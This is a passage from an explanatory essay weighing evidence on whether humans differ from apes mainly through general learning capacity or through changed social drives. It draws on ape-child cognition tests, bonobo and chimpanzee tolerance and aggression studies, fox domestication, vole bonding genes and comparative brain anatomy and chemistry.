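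A small difference in procedure can matter a lot. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at a toy from where they were, while every ape went up to the food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres from the children, and the food was six metres from the apes. When Leavens and other researchers offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used with the children, roughly half communicated from where they were.

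Some of the criticism applies only weakly to Herrmann's study. Leavens and his colleagues say that the apes in all nine studies were in cages and the children weren't, but for most of Herrmann's tasks the children also sat behind a plexiglas window. The apes don't seem to have been more nervous than the children, because they approached new people and objects more readily. Herrmann and her colleagues add that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the animal's partner was human or of its own species.

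A cage or an unfamiliar tester should have lowered the apes' scores on every task, but the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks. Unfair testing conditions could explain the results only if they mainly affected the social tasks.

Experience could give children an advantage on social tasks. According to Leavens and his colleagues, human babies take about nine months to learn to follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. Researchers have often given apes a few minutes' exposure to pointing on an afternoon or two, then concluded that apes can't follow it. In one study, the apes as a group understood pointing less well than the children, but the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children.

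Learning by watching accounts for much of the social gap Herrmann found, but how well apes do it also depends on their upbringing. Tomasello's three human-raised apes copied about as well as two-year-olds, so the 10% that Herrmann's chimpanzees scored may not be a fixed limit of the species.

In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call had already replied to similar criticism from Christophe Boesch. They argue that experiments control for most of the differences he raised, and that there is no evidence that captive apes are less capable than wild ones. If anything, they say, captive apes are more capable, especially those raised by humans. This is a fair defence of testing captive apes, but it also supports Leavens's view that upbringing affects the results.

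The criticism does not remove the children's social lead, but it makes the cause uncertain. The lead could come from a special mechanism or from two and a half years among people who constantly point, talk and demonstrate things.

The difference in age, by contrast, makes a general advantage more likely. The children in Herrmann's study scored as well on the physical tasks as chimpanzees who were on average four times their age. Ten-year-old children, who would be about as old as those chimpanzees, would be expected to score higher.

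### The argument for a general difference

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can store and pass between parts of the mind in a given time. They think this one genetic difference can explain language, tool use and social reasoning without a special adaptation for each.

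Their main complaint is that tests of special skills also test general ones. Suppose an ape has to work out where someone will look for a hidden grape. It must remember where the grape was, who saw it move and where it is now. If it fails, it may not understand other minds, or it may have lost track of these details. Researchers can't tell which unless they know how the species differ in memory, attention and speed of learning.

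These abilities do seem to differ, even in tasks that have nothing to do with people:

| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd one out of three objects (90% correct) | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 |
| Learn to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | 30 trials | Macaques 400 |
| Repeat a series of taps on different spots | Above chance up to six | Baboons consistently above chance only at three and four |
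| Remember where six numerals flashed on a screen | 80% correct | Chimpanzees 65%, after a year of practice |
| Keep track of cards in a game of matching pairs | Over 12 cards | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 |

(Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the 203 trials as a fifth of the chimpanzees' number, although it is less than a tenth. One of the figures may be wrong, but the difference is large either way.)

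The odd-one-out task is strong evidence that children's advantage is general, because no species evolved a special skill for choosing between wooden blocks. But children may be helped by knowing that adults set puzzles and that puzzles have rules. The numeral task is weaker evidence for a large difference, because with five numerals instead of six, the chimpanzees were mostly within the human range. They can therefore hold almost as much in mind for a moment as humans can, at least after a lot of practice.

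Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a little more memory could produce a new *kind* of ability. A learner that can remember only AB or ABA has no way to notice the repetition in ABAB. More precisely, a sequence contains a pattern worth learning only if some rule for producing it is shorter than the sequence itself:

length of the shortest rule < length of the sequence

Researchers used a computer model to compare every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it. For short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns began to appear once the learner could remember more than four or five items.

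Computer science has a similar result. A machine with a small, fixed memory can check whether a string repeats AB over and over. It can't check whether a string of any length consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, because it would have to count the As, and the count can outgrow its memory. Because this result concerns strings of unlimited length, it shows how a difference in amount can become a difference in kind, but not that this happened in human evolution.

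Many human ideas require holding four things in mind. To see that a dog is to a wolf as a cat is to a cougar, you have to compare one relationship with another. Judging someone who steals from a stranger may require the same kind of comparison, if it involves seeing that what the thief did to the stranger is like what someone once did to you. Chimpanzees that punish those who steal from them but ignore other thefts could then lack the ability to make this comparison rather than the motive to punish. However, chimpanzees prefer to beg from individuals they have seen feeding others, so they can follow at least some interactions that don't involve them.

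The strongest evidence that social understanding depends on general capacity comes from child development. Until about age five, children usually fail *false-belief tasks*, in which they predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a finding that the ability to handle several relationships at once explains 80% of the age-related differences in how well three- to five-year-olds do on these tasks. Children who are good at non-social puzzles that require this ability also tend to be good at understanding mistaken beliefs.

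But many abilities, including vocabulary, improve between ages three and five, so all of them will be related to age. A link among children, like heritability, also doesn't show why children differ from chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves say that differences within a species might have different causes from differences between species.

Herrmann's results are a problem for the theory. Chimpanzees did better than the children at tracking food that had changed places and at adding up quantities. Both tasks need memory, so a species with much more general capacity should have done better at them. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that children overtake chimpanzees in general reasoning only between about three and five, after the age of the children Herrmann tested. But then greater capacity can't easily explain why those children were already so far ahead on the social tasks.

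Those who think the advantage is general answer that learning from others is harder than it looks, because the learner has to take in a brief demonstration at the demonstrator's pace. In one experiment with a three-stage puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages by watching, but only children aged three and four managed all three. This result fits a limit on capacity, but such a limit doesn't explain Herrmann's results very well, because those puzzles were simple and the chimpanzees still seldom solved them.

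The theory is also hard to test, because capacity is hard to measure. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity may vary with the type of information, such as social interactions or objects. If researchers infer an animal's capacity from how well it does on a task, they can't use that capacity to explain the result. The theory probably explains much of what happens after the age of three, but children's earlier social lead seems to need another explanation, either a special interest in people or a lot of practice with them.

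### Waiting for a larger reward

Self-control matters more directly for values, since sharing, keeping promises and obeying rules often mean giving up something good now. Researchers can test it by letting an animal find food in one place several times, then moving the food and seeing how soon the animal stops going to the old place. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that on tests like this, large-brained animals such as apes, elephants and dolphins show the most control, and marmosets and rats the least. Children are ahead of other primates by the age of two or three. Herrmann's two-year-olds also showed more self-control than the apes, so the children's lead at that age wasn't entirely social.

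This is good evidence that larger brains help with self-control, but self-control doesn't make an animal generous. Marmosets are among the worst at controlling themselves, yet in Judith Burkart's experiments they fed their companions much more readily than chimpanzees did.

Humans aren't always more patient than apes, either. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, first gave five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two pieces of grape immediately and six later. They adjusted the delay until each ape chose both options about equally often. The average delay at that point was 123 seconds for the chimpanzees and 74 for the bonobos. Most other animals in similar experiments had waited less than a minute, and often only a few seconds.

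Rosati and her colleagues then set the delay at two minutes and compared 19 chimpanzees with 40 people from Harvard and a research institute in Leipzig. The people chose their favourite from snacks such as M&M's, peanuts and popcorn.

| | Chose the larger reward when it came immediately | Chose it when it came after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, food | 89% | 72% |
| People, food | 78% | 19% |
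| People, money | Not tested | 57% |

In the last row, another 20 people chose between 20 cents immediately and 60 cents after two minutes. Eight waited every time, which nobody had done for food. So the people who turned down the extra snacks weren't just unwilling to sit through a dull experiment.

People became far more patient when they answered questions about imaginary sums, such as $31 today or $59 in 150 days. Economists often describe such choices with the formula

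V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a reward seems worth now, A is its size, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Rosati's volunteers had an average k of 0.0116 per day. At that rate, $60 in 172 days seems worth $20 today, because 60 / (1 + 0.0116 × 172) ≈ 20. The chimpanzees were also choosing between a reward and one three times as large, and treated them as equal at about two minutes. The same formula gives them a k of about 0.016 per *second*.

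We can't conclude from this that people are vastly more patient than chimpanzees, or from the snacks that they are less patient. The chimpanzees were choosing real food and had to sit and wait for it, while the people answering questions could imagine getting on with their lives in the meantime. Rosati and her colleagues also acknowledge that the two species may not have wanted the food equally, although the people were asked not to eat for an hour beforehand and showed no sign of getting full.

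### From ability to wants

Rosati's volunteers were obviously able to wait two minutes, but they mostly didn't want to for just four more peanuts. The opposite confusion is possible in Herrmann's experiment. A toddler who enjoys watching people will see how an adult solves a puzzle, while an ape that wants the reward just as much may look elsewhere. The ape would then seem worse at learning by watching partly because it found people less interesting, and a test meant to measure skill would have detected a difference in drives.

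Greater capacity doesn't determine what an animal will want either, because foresight helps an animal cheat as well as share. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow for new drives. They see no genetic evidence of special circuits for language or for understanding other minds, but they report growing evidence of species-specific circuits for "general learning and motivation". They could therefore be right that humans reason better because humans can handle more information, even if humans care more about strangers because what they find rewarding changed.

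Leavens and his colleagues would like researchers to train apes for long periods in human ways of communicating before testing them. They cite several apes that already seem to point to tell people things. Many of these apes were answering questions such as "Where is your nose?", but a bonobo called Matata sometimes pointed towards distant noises on walks in the woods. If most apes began pointing to inform people after enough practice, a lack of experience would seem to explain why they usually don't. If they learned to point as well as any child but still did it mainly to ask for food, the difference would more likely be in what they want.

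## Related species with similar brains and different social behaviour

Bonobos and chimpanzees are equally closely related to humans, and their brains are about the same size. Yet people often describe bonobos as peaceful and chimpanzees as violent. If the two species do treat others differently, brain size can't be the cause of the difference.

In the earlier formula for the value of sharing, V = −c + Hf + m, H is the learner's foresight. If H is much the same in chimpanzees and bonobos, the difference in sharing must come from the cost of the food (c), the friendly treatment that follows (f) or the innate reward when another eats (m). Only m is a drive. A chimpanzee could share less than a bonobo just because food is scarcer where it lives, or because it grew up among less friendly companions.

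### Eating from the same dish

Brian Hare helped establish bonobos' reputation for tolerance. In *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task*, Hare, Melis and colleagues (2007) let pairs of bonobos or chimpanzees into a room with fruit in one or two dishes. Bonobo pairs ate together in an average of 4.4 of six trials, compared with 2.8 for chimpanzee pairs.

Pairs of chimpanzees and pairs of bonobos had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring two food dishes within reach. The two species did equally well when both dishes held food. When all the food was in one dish, the bonobos cooperated more, although most of the chimpanzees had far more practice. One chimpanzee in each successful pair took at least 93% of the pieces, while no bonobo took more than 68%.

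But the bonobos lived at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the chimpanzees at one in Uganda, so their surroundings also differed. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the main tests with apes at Leipzig Zoo. There, the two species ate together about equally often, but the bonobos again cooperated more when the food was in one dish. Greater tolerance therefore may not explain their cooperation. The study tested only one group of each species, so the difference could also be between those groups rather than between the species.

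Larger samples support this caution. In 2023, van Leeuwen and colleagues put food in a limited area for 16 groups of bonobos and chimpanzees, 225 apes in all, and counted how many came to eat together. On average, 34% of the group did so in both species. Groups differed greatly, even within one sanctuary, and once an ape's group was known, its species didn't help predict the result. *Drivers of Dyadic Cofeeding Tolerance in Pan* also finds no consistent difference between the species when pairs eat together. The paper notes that captivity may hide a difference, because wild chimpanzees have to compete for patchier, more seasonal food.

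### Letting a stranger in

Bonobos are most unusual in how they treat strangers. Hare and Kwetuenda (2010), in *Bonobos voluntarily share their own food with others*, found that bonobos would let another bonobo in from the next room and eat with it rather than eat alone. Tan and Hare (2013), in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, ran four experiments to find out why.

In the first experiment, a bonobo entered a room with a pile of food. A groupmate waited behind one locked door and a stranger behind another. The bonobo could eat everything or unlock a door. The 14 bonobos tested unlocked a door before the food was gone in 51 of 70 trials. Nine of them released the stranger first more often than the groupmate, and three did the opposite. The preference was only just significant for complete strangers, and was not significant when Tan and Hare included bonobos that had met before. In the second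 experiment, one of the two locked rooms was empty, and the bonobos preferred the occupied room only if it held a stranger.

The bonobos might have been giving up food for the chance to meet a stranger. In the third experiment, a bonobo could therefore pull a rope to help another reach food, but pulling it didn't bring the two any closer together. Bonobos pulled the rope in 40% of trials when this helped a stranger, and in 12% when the stranger was in a room where it couldn't reach the food. For groupmates, the figures were 54% and 24%.

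The fourth experiment was the same except that the helper could reach the food too, so helping meant sharing it. None of the seven bonobos helped in any trial. The m in the formula seems to be worth more to a bonobo than the effort of pulling a rope but less than a few slices of banana. The bonobos gave up food in the first two experiments probably because they wanted company.

Nobody has given chimpanzees the same test, because putting strangers together could get one of them killed. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees in 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos in four communities. Wild bonobos from neighbouring communities sometimes travel and groom together for days, and *Food Sharing across Borders* reports that they have shared meat.

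Bonobo encounters can still turn violent. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male attacked a mother from another community in August 2024. Fifteen minutes later, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old baby. Her adolescent brother dragged and dropped it, and then the siblings' mother carried it until it died the next day. Gareta García and colleagues don't think the attackers meant to kill the baby, since nobody saw them attack it and the siblings' mother tried to nurse it.

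Bonobos and chimpanzees could have the same social drives but differ innately in how those drives respond to strangers. The same may be true of humans and chimpanzees. But young apes could also learn what to expect of strangers by watching their elders. Adult bonobos groom members of neighbouring groups, while adult chimpanzees attack them.

### Who attacks whom

The strongest challenge to bonobos' peaceful reputation comes from studies of fights within communities. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania. Observers followed one male at a time, for more than 9,000 hours in total, and recorded every charge, chase and blow he gave or received.

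| Wild males | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive acts per hour (median) | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Acts per hour with physical contact (median) | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of acts in which the male attacked a female | 3% | 32% |
| Share of acts in which a female attacked the male | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the male's attacks in which he had male allies | 1% | 13% |

Male bonobos were involved in aggression almost three times as often as male chimpanzees, but they rarely attacked females and almost never ganged up. In both species, males who made more physical attacks also mated more often with females showing signs of fertility.

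Male chimpanzees may fight less often because their fights are more dangerous. Mouginot and colleagues refer to the *hawk-dove game*, a simple model of conflict in which two animals want the same prize and each can fight or back down. If a lost fight costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at

share of animals that fight = value of the prize / cost of losing a fight

In the hawk-dove model of animal conflict, if a prize is worth 2 units and losing a fight does 4 units of harm, half the animals fight at equilibrium. If opponents can call in allies, so that losing does 8 units of harm, only a quarter fight. Two species could therefore differ a lot in how often they fight even if both want food, mates and rank equally strongly.

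Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, with or without physical contact. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. But they also cite a study of wild apes at two sites in which male chimpanzees made more physical attacks than male bonobos.

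In both the zoos and the forests Mouginot studied, female bonobos attack males more than female chimpanzees do, and male chimpanzees direct more of their aggression at females than male bonobos do. Zoo apes don't have to search for food or defend a territory, so their present surroundings probably don't fully explain the difference. It could still be a tradition, because zoo bonobos grow up with bonobos and zoo chimpanzees with chimpanzees.

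Differences in food supply may have started the divergence. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes a theory that a steadier supply let female bonobos stay together all year, join forces against aggressive males and choose gentler mates. Hare, Richard Wrangham and a colleague proposed that this was *self-domestication*, in which bonobos evolved to be less aggressive much as farm animals did, but without humans breeding them.

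Mouginot's results are a problem for this theory. Two males with the highest rates of physical attack had fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the male bonobos in her sample, so selection at Kokolopori doesn't seem to act against aggression in general. It may still act against attacking females or killing rivals. Similarly, dogs gang up on other groups less than wolves do, but they aren't less aggressive in every way within their own group.

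### Breeding foxes for tameness

An experiment on foxes gives much better evidence that selection can change social motives, because the experimenters chose which animals bred. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in the Soviet Union in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, who ran it after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. The experimenters bred only the tamest 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people.

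By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These "elite" pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population after about forty years.

Trut and her colleagues checked whether the mothers' behaviour was responsible by swapping newborn pups between mothers and even transplanting embryos. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. A standard formula predicts how fast a trait with this heritability should change:

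R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents are above their generation's average, and R is how far their offspring are above that same average. Choosing the top 5% of males and the top 20% of females gives an S of about 1.7 standard deviations, so with a heritability of 0.35, R is about 0.35 × 1.7 ≈ 0.6. After three generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than about 96% of the original population. This is a rough guide, because tests measure tameness imperfectly and heritability can change during selection.

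The foxes may have inherited less fear and then learned to like people, rather than inheriting a new drive to like them. Trut reports that ordinary farm-bred pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, and the tame ones at nine weeks or later. *Being a Dog*, a review of domestication, adds that tame foxes have much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. A pup that stays unafraid for longer has more time to learn that people are pleasant. If this is what happened, a small inherited change in fear had a large effect on what the foxes learned to want.

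A similar change in timing could help explain the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees. Harvard University (2010) reported research in which young chimpanzees shared food but grew out of it, while bonobos kept sharing.

Brain size doesn't explain the foxes' tameness. In *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021), Erin Hecht and colleagues found that the tame foxes and foxes bred to be more aggressive towards people both had more grey matter in several regions than ordinary farm foxes.

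The experiment is less reliable as a model of how wild animals become domesticated. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeding had begun in the nineteenth century. *Fear and Foxes* explains that breeders there valued foxes with fine fur that could reproduce in captivity, and very frightened foxes probably seldom reproduced. Belyaev's foxes may therefore have lost much of a wild fox's fear before his experiment began.

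Lord and colleagues mainly criticised the *domestication syndrome*, the idea that selection for tameness also brings changes such as floppy ears, curly tails, white patches and shorter faces. They pointed out that some farmed foxes had some of these traits before Belyaev started breeding for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports them, though its sample of skulls was small. The skulls of wild foxes differed more from those of both ordinary and tame farmed foxes than the two farmed groups differed from each other.

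This means that ten generations is too low an estimate of how long it takes to turn a wild animal into a friendly one. It doesn't cast doubt on the change in behaviour after 1959, which the experimenters measured in each generation.

### One receptor in a vole

Foxes show that social motives can change quickly, but they don't show which genes have to change. Voles seemed to offer a simple answer. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and closely related meadow voles generally don't. Researchers measure the difference by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger, both tethered, and recording which one it huddles with.

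Miranda Lim and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene*, used a virus to add receptors for the hormone vasopressin to male meadow voles. They targeted the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, where prairie voles have many of these receptors. Unlike untreated males, the treated males preferred their partners to strangers.

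Each vole still had to learn who its partner was, and the extra receptors probably helped its brain connect a particular female's smell with reward. As with the rats that sought out salt water, an innate system acted on something the animal had learned.

Drugs that blocked the receptor for the hormone oxytocin stopped prairie voles from forming pair bonds, which suggested that oxytocin was also essential for bonding. But in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles without a working receptor. Both males and females still formed bonds, and the females could still raise pups, although less successfully.

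Other systems may have compensated as these voles developed, or the drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor. The result doesn't contradict Lim's, since one experiment added a receptor and the other removed a different one. But it makes looking for a single gene for attachment risky. One gene can shift an existing system towards a new behaviour even if that behaviour usually depends on many genes. So if researchers find a human version of a social gene that chimpanzees lack, they can't infer much about human motives from the gene alone.

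### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Wrangham and Hare think humans, like bonobos, became tamer through natural selection. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Wrangham distinguishes *reactive* aggression, such as hitting someone who has just insulted you, from *proactive* aggression, such as planning an ambush. He argues that humans have much less reactive aggression than chimpanzees do, but plenty of proactive aggression. This would explain how people can sit calmly on a crowded plane and also organise wars.

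Wrangham thinks language let men conspire to kill violent bullies safely, and that over many generations these killings removed genes for a hot temper. Hare puts more weight on the advantages of being friendly, since tolerant people would have had more partners to cooperate with and learn from. Both explanations involve a change in innate drives, but Wrangham's also requires ancestors who were already clever enough to plot.

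Supporters of the self-domestication hypothesis look for signs of domestication in human bones. *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (Cieri et al., 2014) compared more than 1,400 skulls and found that brow ridges had shrunk and faces had become shorter over about the past 80,000 years. The paper suggests that lower testosterone, or a weaker response to it, made people gentler and also reduced their brow ridges. But only 13 of the skulls were older than 80,000 years, and faces may have changed for other reasons, such as softer food.

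The genetic evidence concerns the *neural crest*, a group of cells in the embryo that helps form the face, the pigment of the skin and the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. One theory is that selection for tameness weakens these cells, which would explain why tame animals also have white patches and short faces. Matteo Zanella and colleagues (2019) found that *BAZ1B*, a gene that affects neural crest cells, influences many genes that changed in modern humans after their split from Neanderthals. People with Williams syndrome, who are often unusually friendly to strangers, lack one copy of *BAZ1B* and of more than twenty other genes.

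This is suggestive, but the experiments used cells in a dish, which are better for studying how a gene affects facial growth than how it affects feelings about strangers. People with Williams syndrome are also missing many other genes, so *BAZ1B* may have little to do with their friendliness.

Both kinds of evidence would be weaker if tameness doesn't reliably change the body. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals have only some of the traits of the domestication syndrome, and that dogs are the main example of the full set. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the traits to changes in how domesticated animals reproduce. If that is right, a short human face is weak evidence about human temperament. Bryon and colleagues also think their results cast doubt on the self-domestication hypothesis,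 since bonobos were supposed to be its clearest wild example.

The speed of the change is much less of a problem. Human ancestors never faced selection as harsh as Belyaev's, but they had far longer. Suppose temper was as heritable as tameness in foxes, and parents were on average a hundredth of a standard deviation calmer than their generation as a whole. By the same formula, each generation would be 0.0035 standard deviations calmer than the last. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 28,000 years, the total change would be 3.5 standard deviations, making the average person calmer than all but about one in 4,000 of their ancestors. So a large change in human motives could have happened without any growth in the brain. This doesn't prove that it did, because nobody knows whether calmer people had more surviving children for that long.

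A calmer temper would explain only some of what people want. Tame foxes enjoy company but don't object when someone robs a stranger, and bonobos wouldn't give up food to a stranger they couldn't touch. Tan and Hare suggest that tolerance evolved first, and that norms and language later extended human generosity to cases where it requires a greater sacrifice. On that account, changes to existing drives made people want to meet strangers, and a larger learner with a culture found reasons to help them.

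## What brains and genomes show

Changes in the cortex would point to a larger learner, while changes in the hypothalamus or brainstem would point to altered drives. Researchers comparing humans with apes have studied the cortex far more closely than the other two regions.

### Counting neurons

When Frans de Waal calls the human brain a scaled-up monkey brain, he is relying on a method of counting cells that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. They dissolve brain tissue into a liquid that breaks the cells open but leaves each cell's nucleus whole. After mixing the liquid evenly, they count the nuclei in a small sample and use a stain to pick out those that came from neurons. Then

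neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei from neurons

*The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain as a Scaled-Up Primate Brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2013) gives an average of 86 billion neurons for humans. Herculano-Houzel's figure for chimpanzees is 28 billion, about a third as many, but she predicted it from their brain size instead of counting neurons.

The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain in the sense that its size and number of neurons fit the rule for other primates. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only ten or eleven times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as large because its neurons also get bigger. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human brain would have only about 12 billion neurons. The human cortex makes up about 82% of the brain's mass but holds roughly a fifth of its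 neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

The human cortex also seems to contain the same kinds of cells as the cortex of other great apes, in much the same proportions. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, or 8 billion more. A human fetus makes its cortical neurons in about 112 days, so it must produce an extra three million an hour. But each layer has the same proportions of cell types in humans and other great apes. Lancaster suggests that the human cortex has more of the same processing units.

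Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts support the view that humans have a larger learner of the same basic kind as other primates. They provide little evidence about drives, because her method divides the brain into the cortex, the cerebellum and everything else, which includes both the hypothalamus and the brainstem. If a new drive needed 100,000 extra neurons, they would be one in 860,000 of the brain's total, and no count of the whole brain could detect them.

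A bigger brain also needs more energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, or 516 for a human brain and 168 for a chimpanzee's. She thinks cooking provided the extra energy. Food from fathers and grandmothers could have helped too, which would fit Sarah Hrdy's view that shared childcare came before large brains.

### A rewired cortex

Some parts of the human cortex are connected differently from those of other primates, so scaling alone doesn't explain how human brains differ. Researchers used to look for what is special about humans mainly in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control. They disagree about whether it is unusually large. Barton and Venditti argued in 2013 that human frontal lobes are no bigger than one would expect, while Donahue and colleagues reported in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex had expanded more than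 other areas.

A group led by Rogier Mars compared connections instead of sizes. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, used scans of 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques. These scans track how water moves through the brain, which reveals the paths of large bundles of nerve fibres. The researchers identified 18 bundles that all three species have. They then described each point on the cortex by how strongly it connects to each bundle, and looked for the chimpanzee point that best matched each human one. They measured the mismatch with

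D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the human point's connections that go to bundle i, and qᵢ is the same share for the chimpanzee point. Suppose there were only three bundles, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the human and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the chimpanzee (invented numbers). Then D is about 0.4. If the shares were identical, D would be zero.

The biggest mismatches were mostly outside the prefrontal cortex. In humans, a fibre bundle called the arcuate fascicle reaches far into the middle of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. This area is active in language tasks on the left and in tasks involving emotion on the right. Another bundle reaches the place where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which people use when working out what someone else believes. In chimpanzees, neither bundle connects strongly to the matching areas. Part of the upper frontal cortex that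 helps with reasoning and working memory also differed between the species.

These are changes to the learner, but they could greatly affect social wants. According to Steven Byrnes's theory, a person with the same drives as a chimpanzee would feel sympathy more often if she were better at judging how others feel.

Some of this wiring may also result from human upbringing. The scans came from adults, who had spent decades talking and thinking about other people. In earlier work that Bryant and colleagues cite, one part of the brain's main speech area already differed between human infants and adult macaques, while a neighbouring part differed only once the humans were adults. That later difference could come from experience or from the inherited timing of brain growth. The chimpanzees were all female, and the labels for each area's function come from experiments on people.

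Below the cortex, the human brain has grown less. Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, compared average scans of the two species:

| Part of the brain | Human volume divided by chimpanzee volume |
|---|---|
| Whole brain | 3.71 |
| Caudate (part of the striatum) | 2.34 |
| Left thalamus | 2.13 |
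| Putamen (part of the striatum) | 1.76 |
| Right globus pallidus | 1.52 |

The striatum as a whole is about twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees, but the rest of the brain has expanded more, so the striatum takes up only about half as large a share of it. Blostein and colleagues conclude that the regions most important for complex thought have expanded, while those that deal with emotion have stayed much the same. This fits the larger-learner view well. But they didn't measure the hypothalamus, and a drive can get stronger without the region behind it getting bigger.

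### Chemistry in the striatum

Mary Ann Raghanti and her colleagues think changes in brain chemistry altered human motives. In *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids* (2018), they report that humans have a unique chemistry in the striatum, which receives dopamine from the midbrain and helps animals learn which actions to repeat. They argue that this chemistry makes people more sensitive to social cues and more inclined to conform and make friends.

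The tissue came from a small sample of 38 individuals from six species, or about six of each, according to Vechnaya Molodost (2018), a Russian website. Scientific American's *Cocktail of Brain Chemicals May Be a Key to What Makes Us Human* reports that humans had more dopamine in the striatum than any of the other species. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas all had more serotonin than the monkeys, and chimpanzees and gorillas had much more acetylcholine than humans. Raghanti links high serotonin to flexible social behaviour and low acetylcholine to reduced aggression.

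A later study, *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans* (Hirter, Miller and colleagues, 2021), extended the result to two areas more closely tied to reward. It found that humans have denser dopamine fibres in both the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum than other great apes and monkeys do. Miranda Lim gave meadow voles extra vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, which made them prefer their partners, so changes there can affect attachment in at least one mammal.

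Denser dopamine fibres are hard to interpret because dopamine has several functions. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error δ depends partly on the reward r, and the learner corrects its estimate by αδ. Denser fibres might mean that social events produce a larger r, which would be a change in drives. They might equally mean a larger α, so that people learn faster from the same rewards. Byrnes himself counts the striatum as part of the learning subsystem. An earlier paper by Raghanti, Edler and colleagues, *Human-specific increase of dopaminergic innervation in a striatal region*, connected extra dopamine fibres in part of the striatum with speech and language. If that connection is right, the extra fibres would help people learn to talk without directly changing what they want.

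Nobody had recorded how the animals in the 2018 study behaved when they were alive, either. Raghanti and Owen Lovejoy planned to examine apes whose behaviour had been observed throughout their lives, to see whether the more aggressive ones had more acetylcholine. Clifford Jolly, an anthropologist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that the link to behaviour was still a hypothesis, though a strong one.

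Raghanti also thinks the chemistry changed first and allowed the brain to grow later. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* (2018) points out that early human ancestors had brains the size of a chimpanzee's. Consistently with this, Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Australopithecus* and its relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons. Their canine teeth had already begun to shrink, which may mean that males fought less. However, fossils don't preserve dopamine. Studies of living species show that human and chimpanzee brain chemistry differs now, but the change could have happened at any time since the lineages split.

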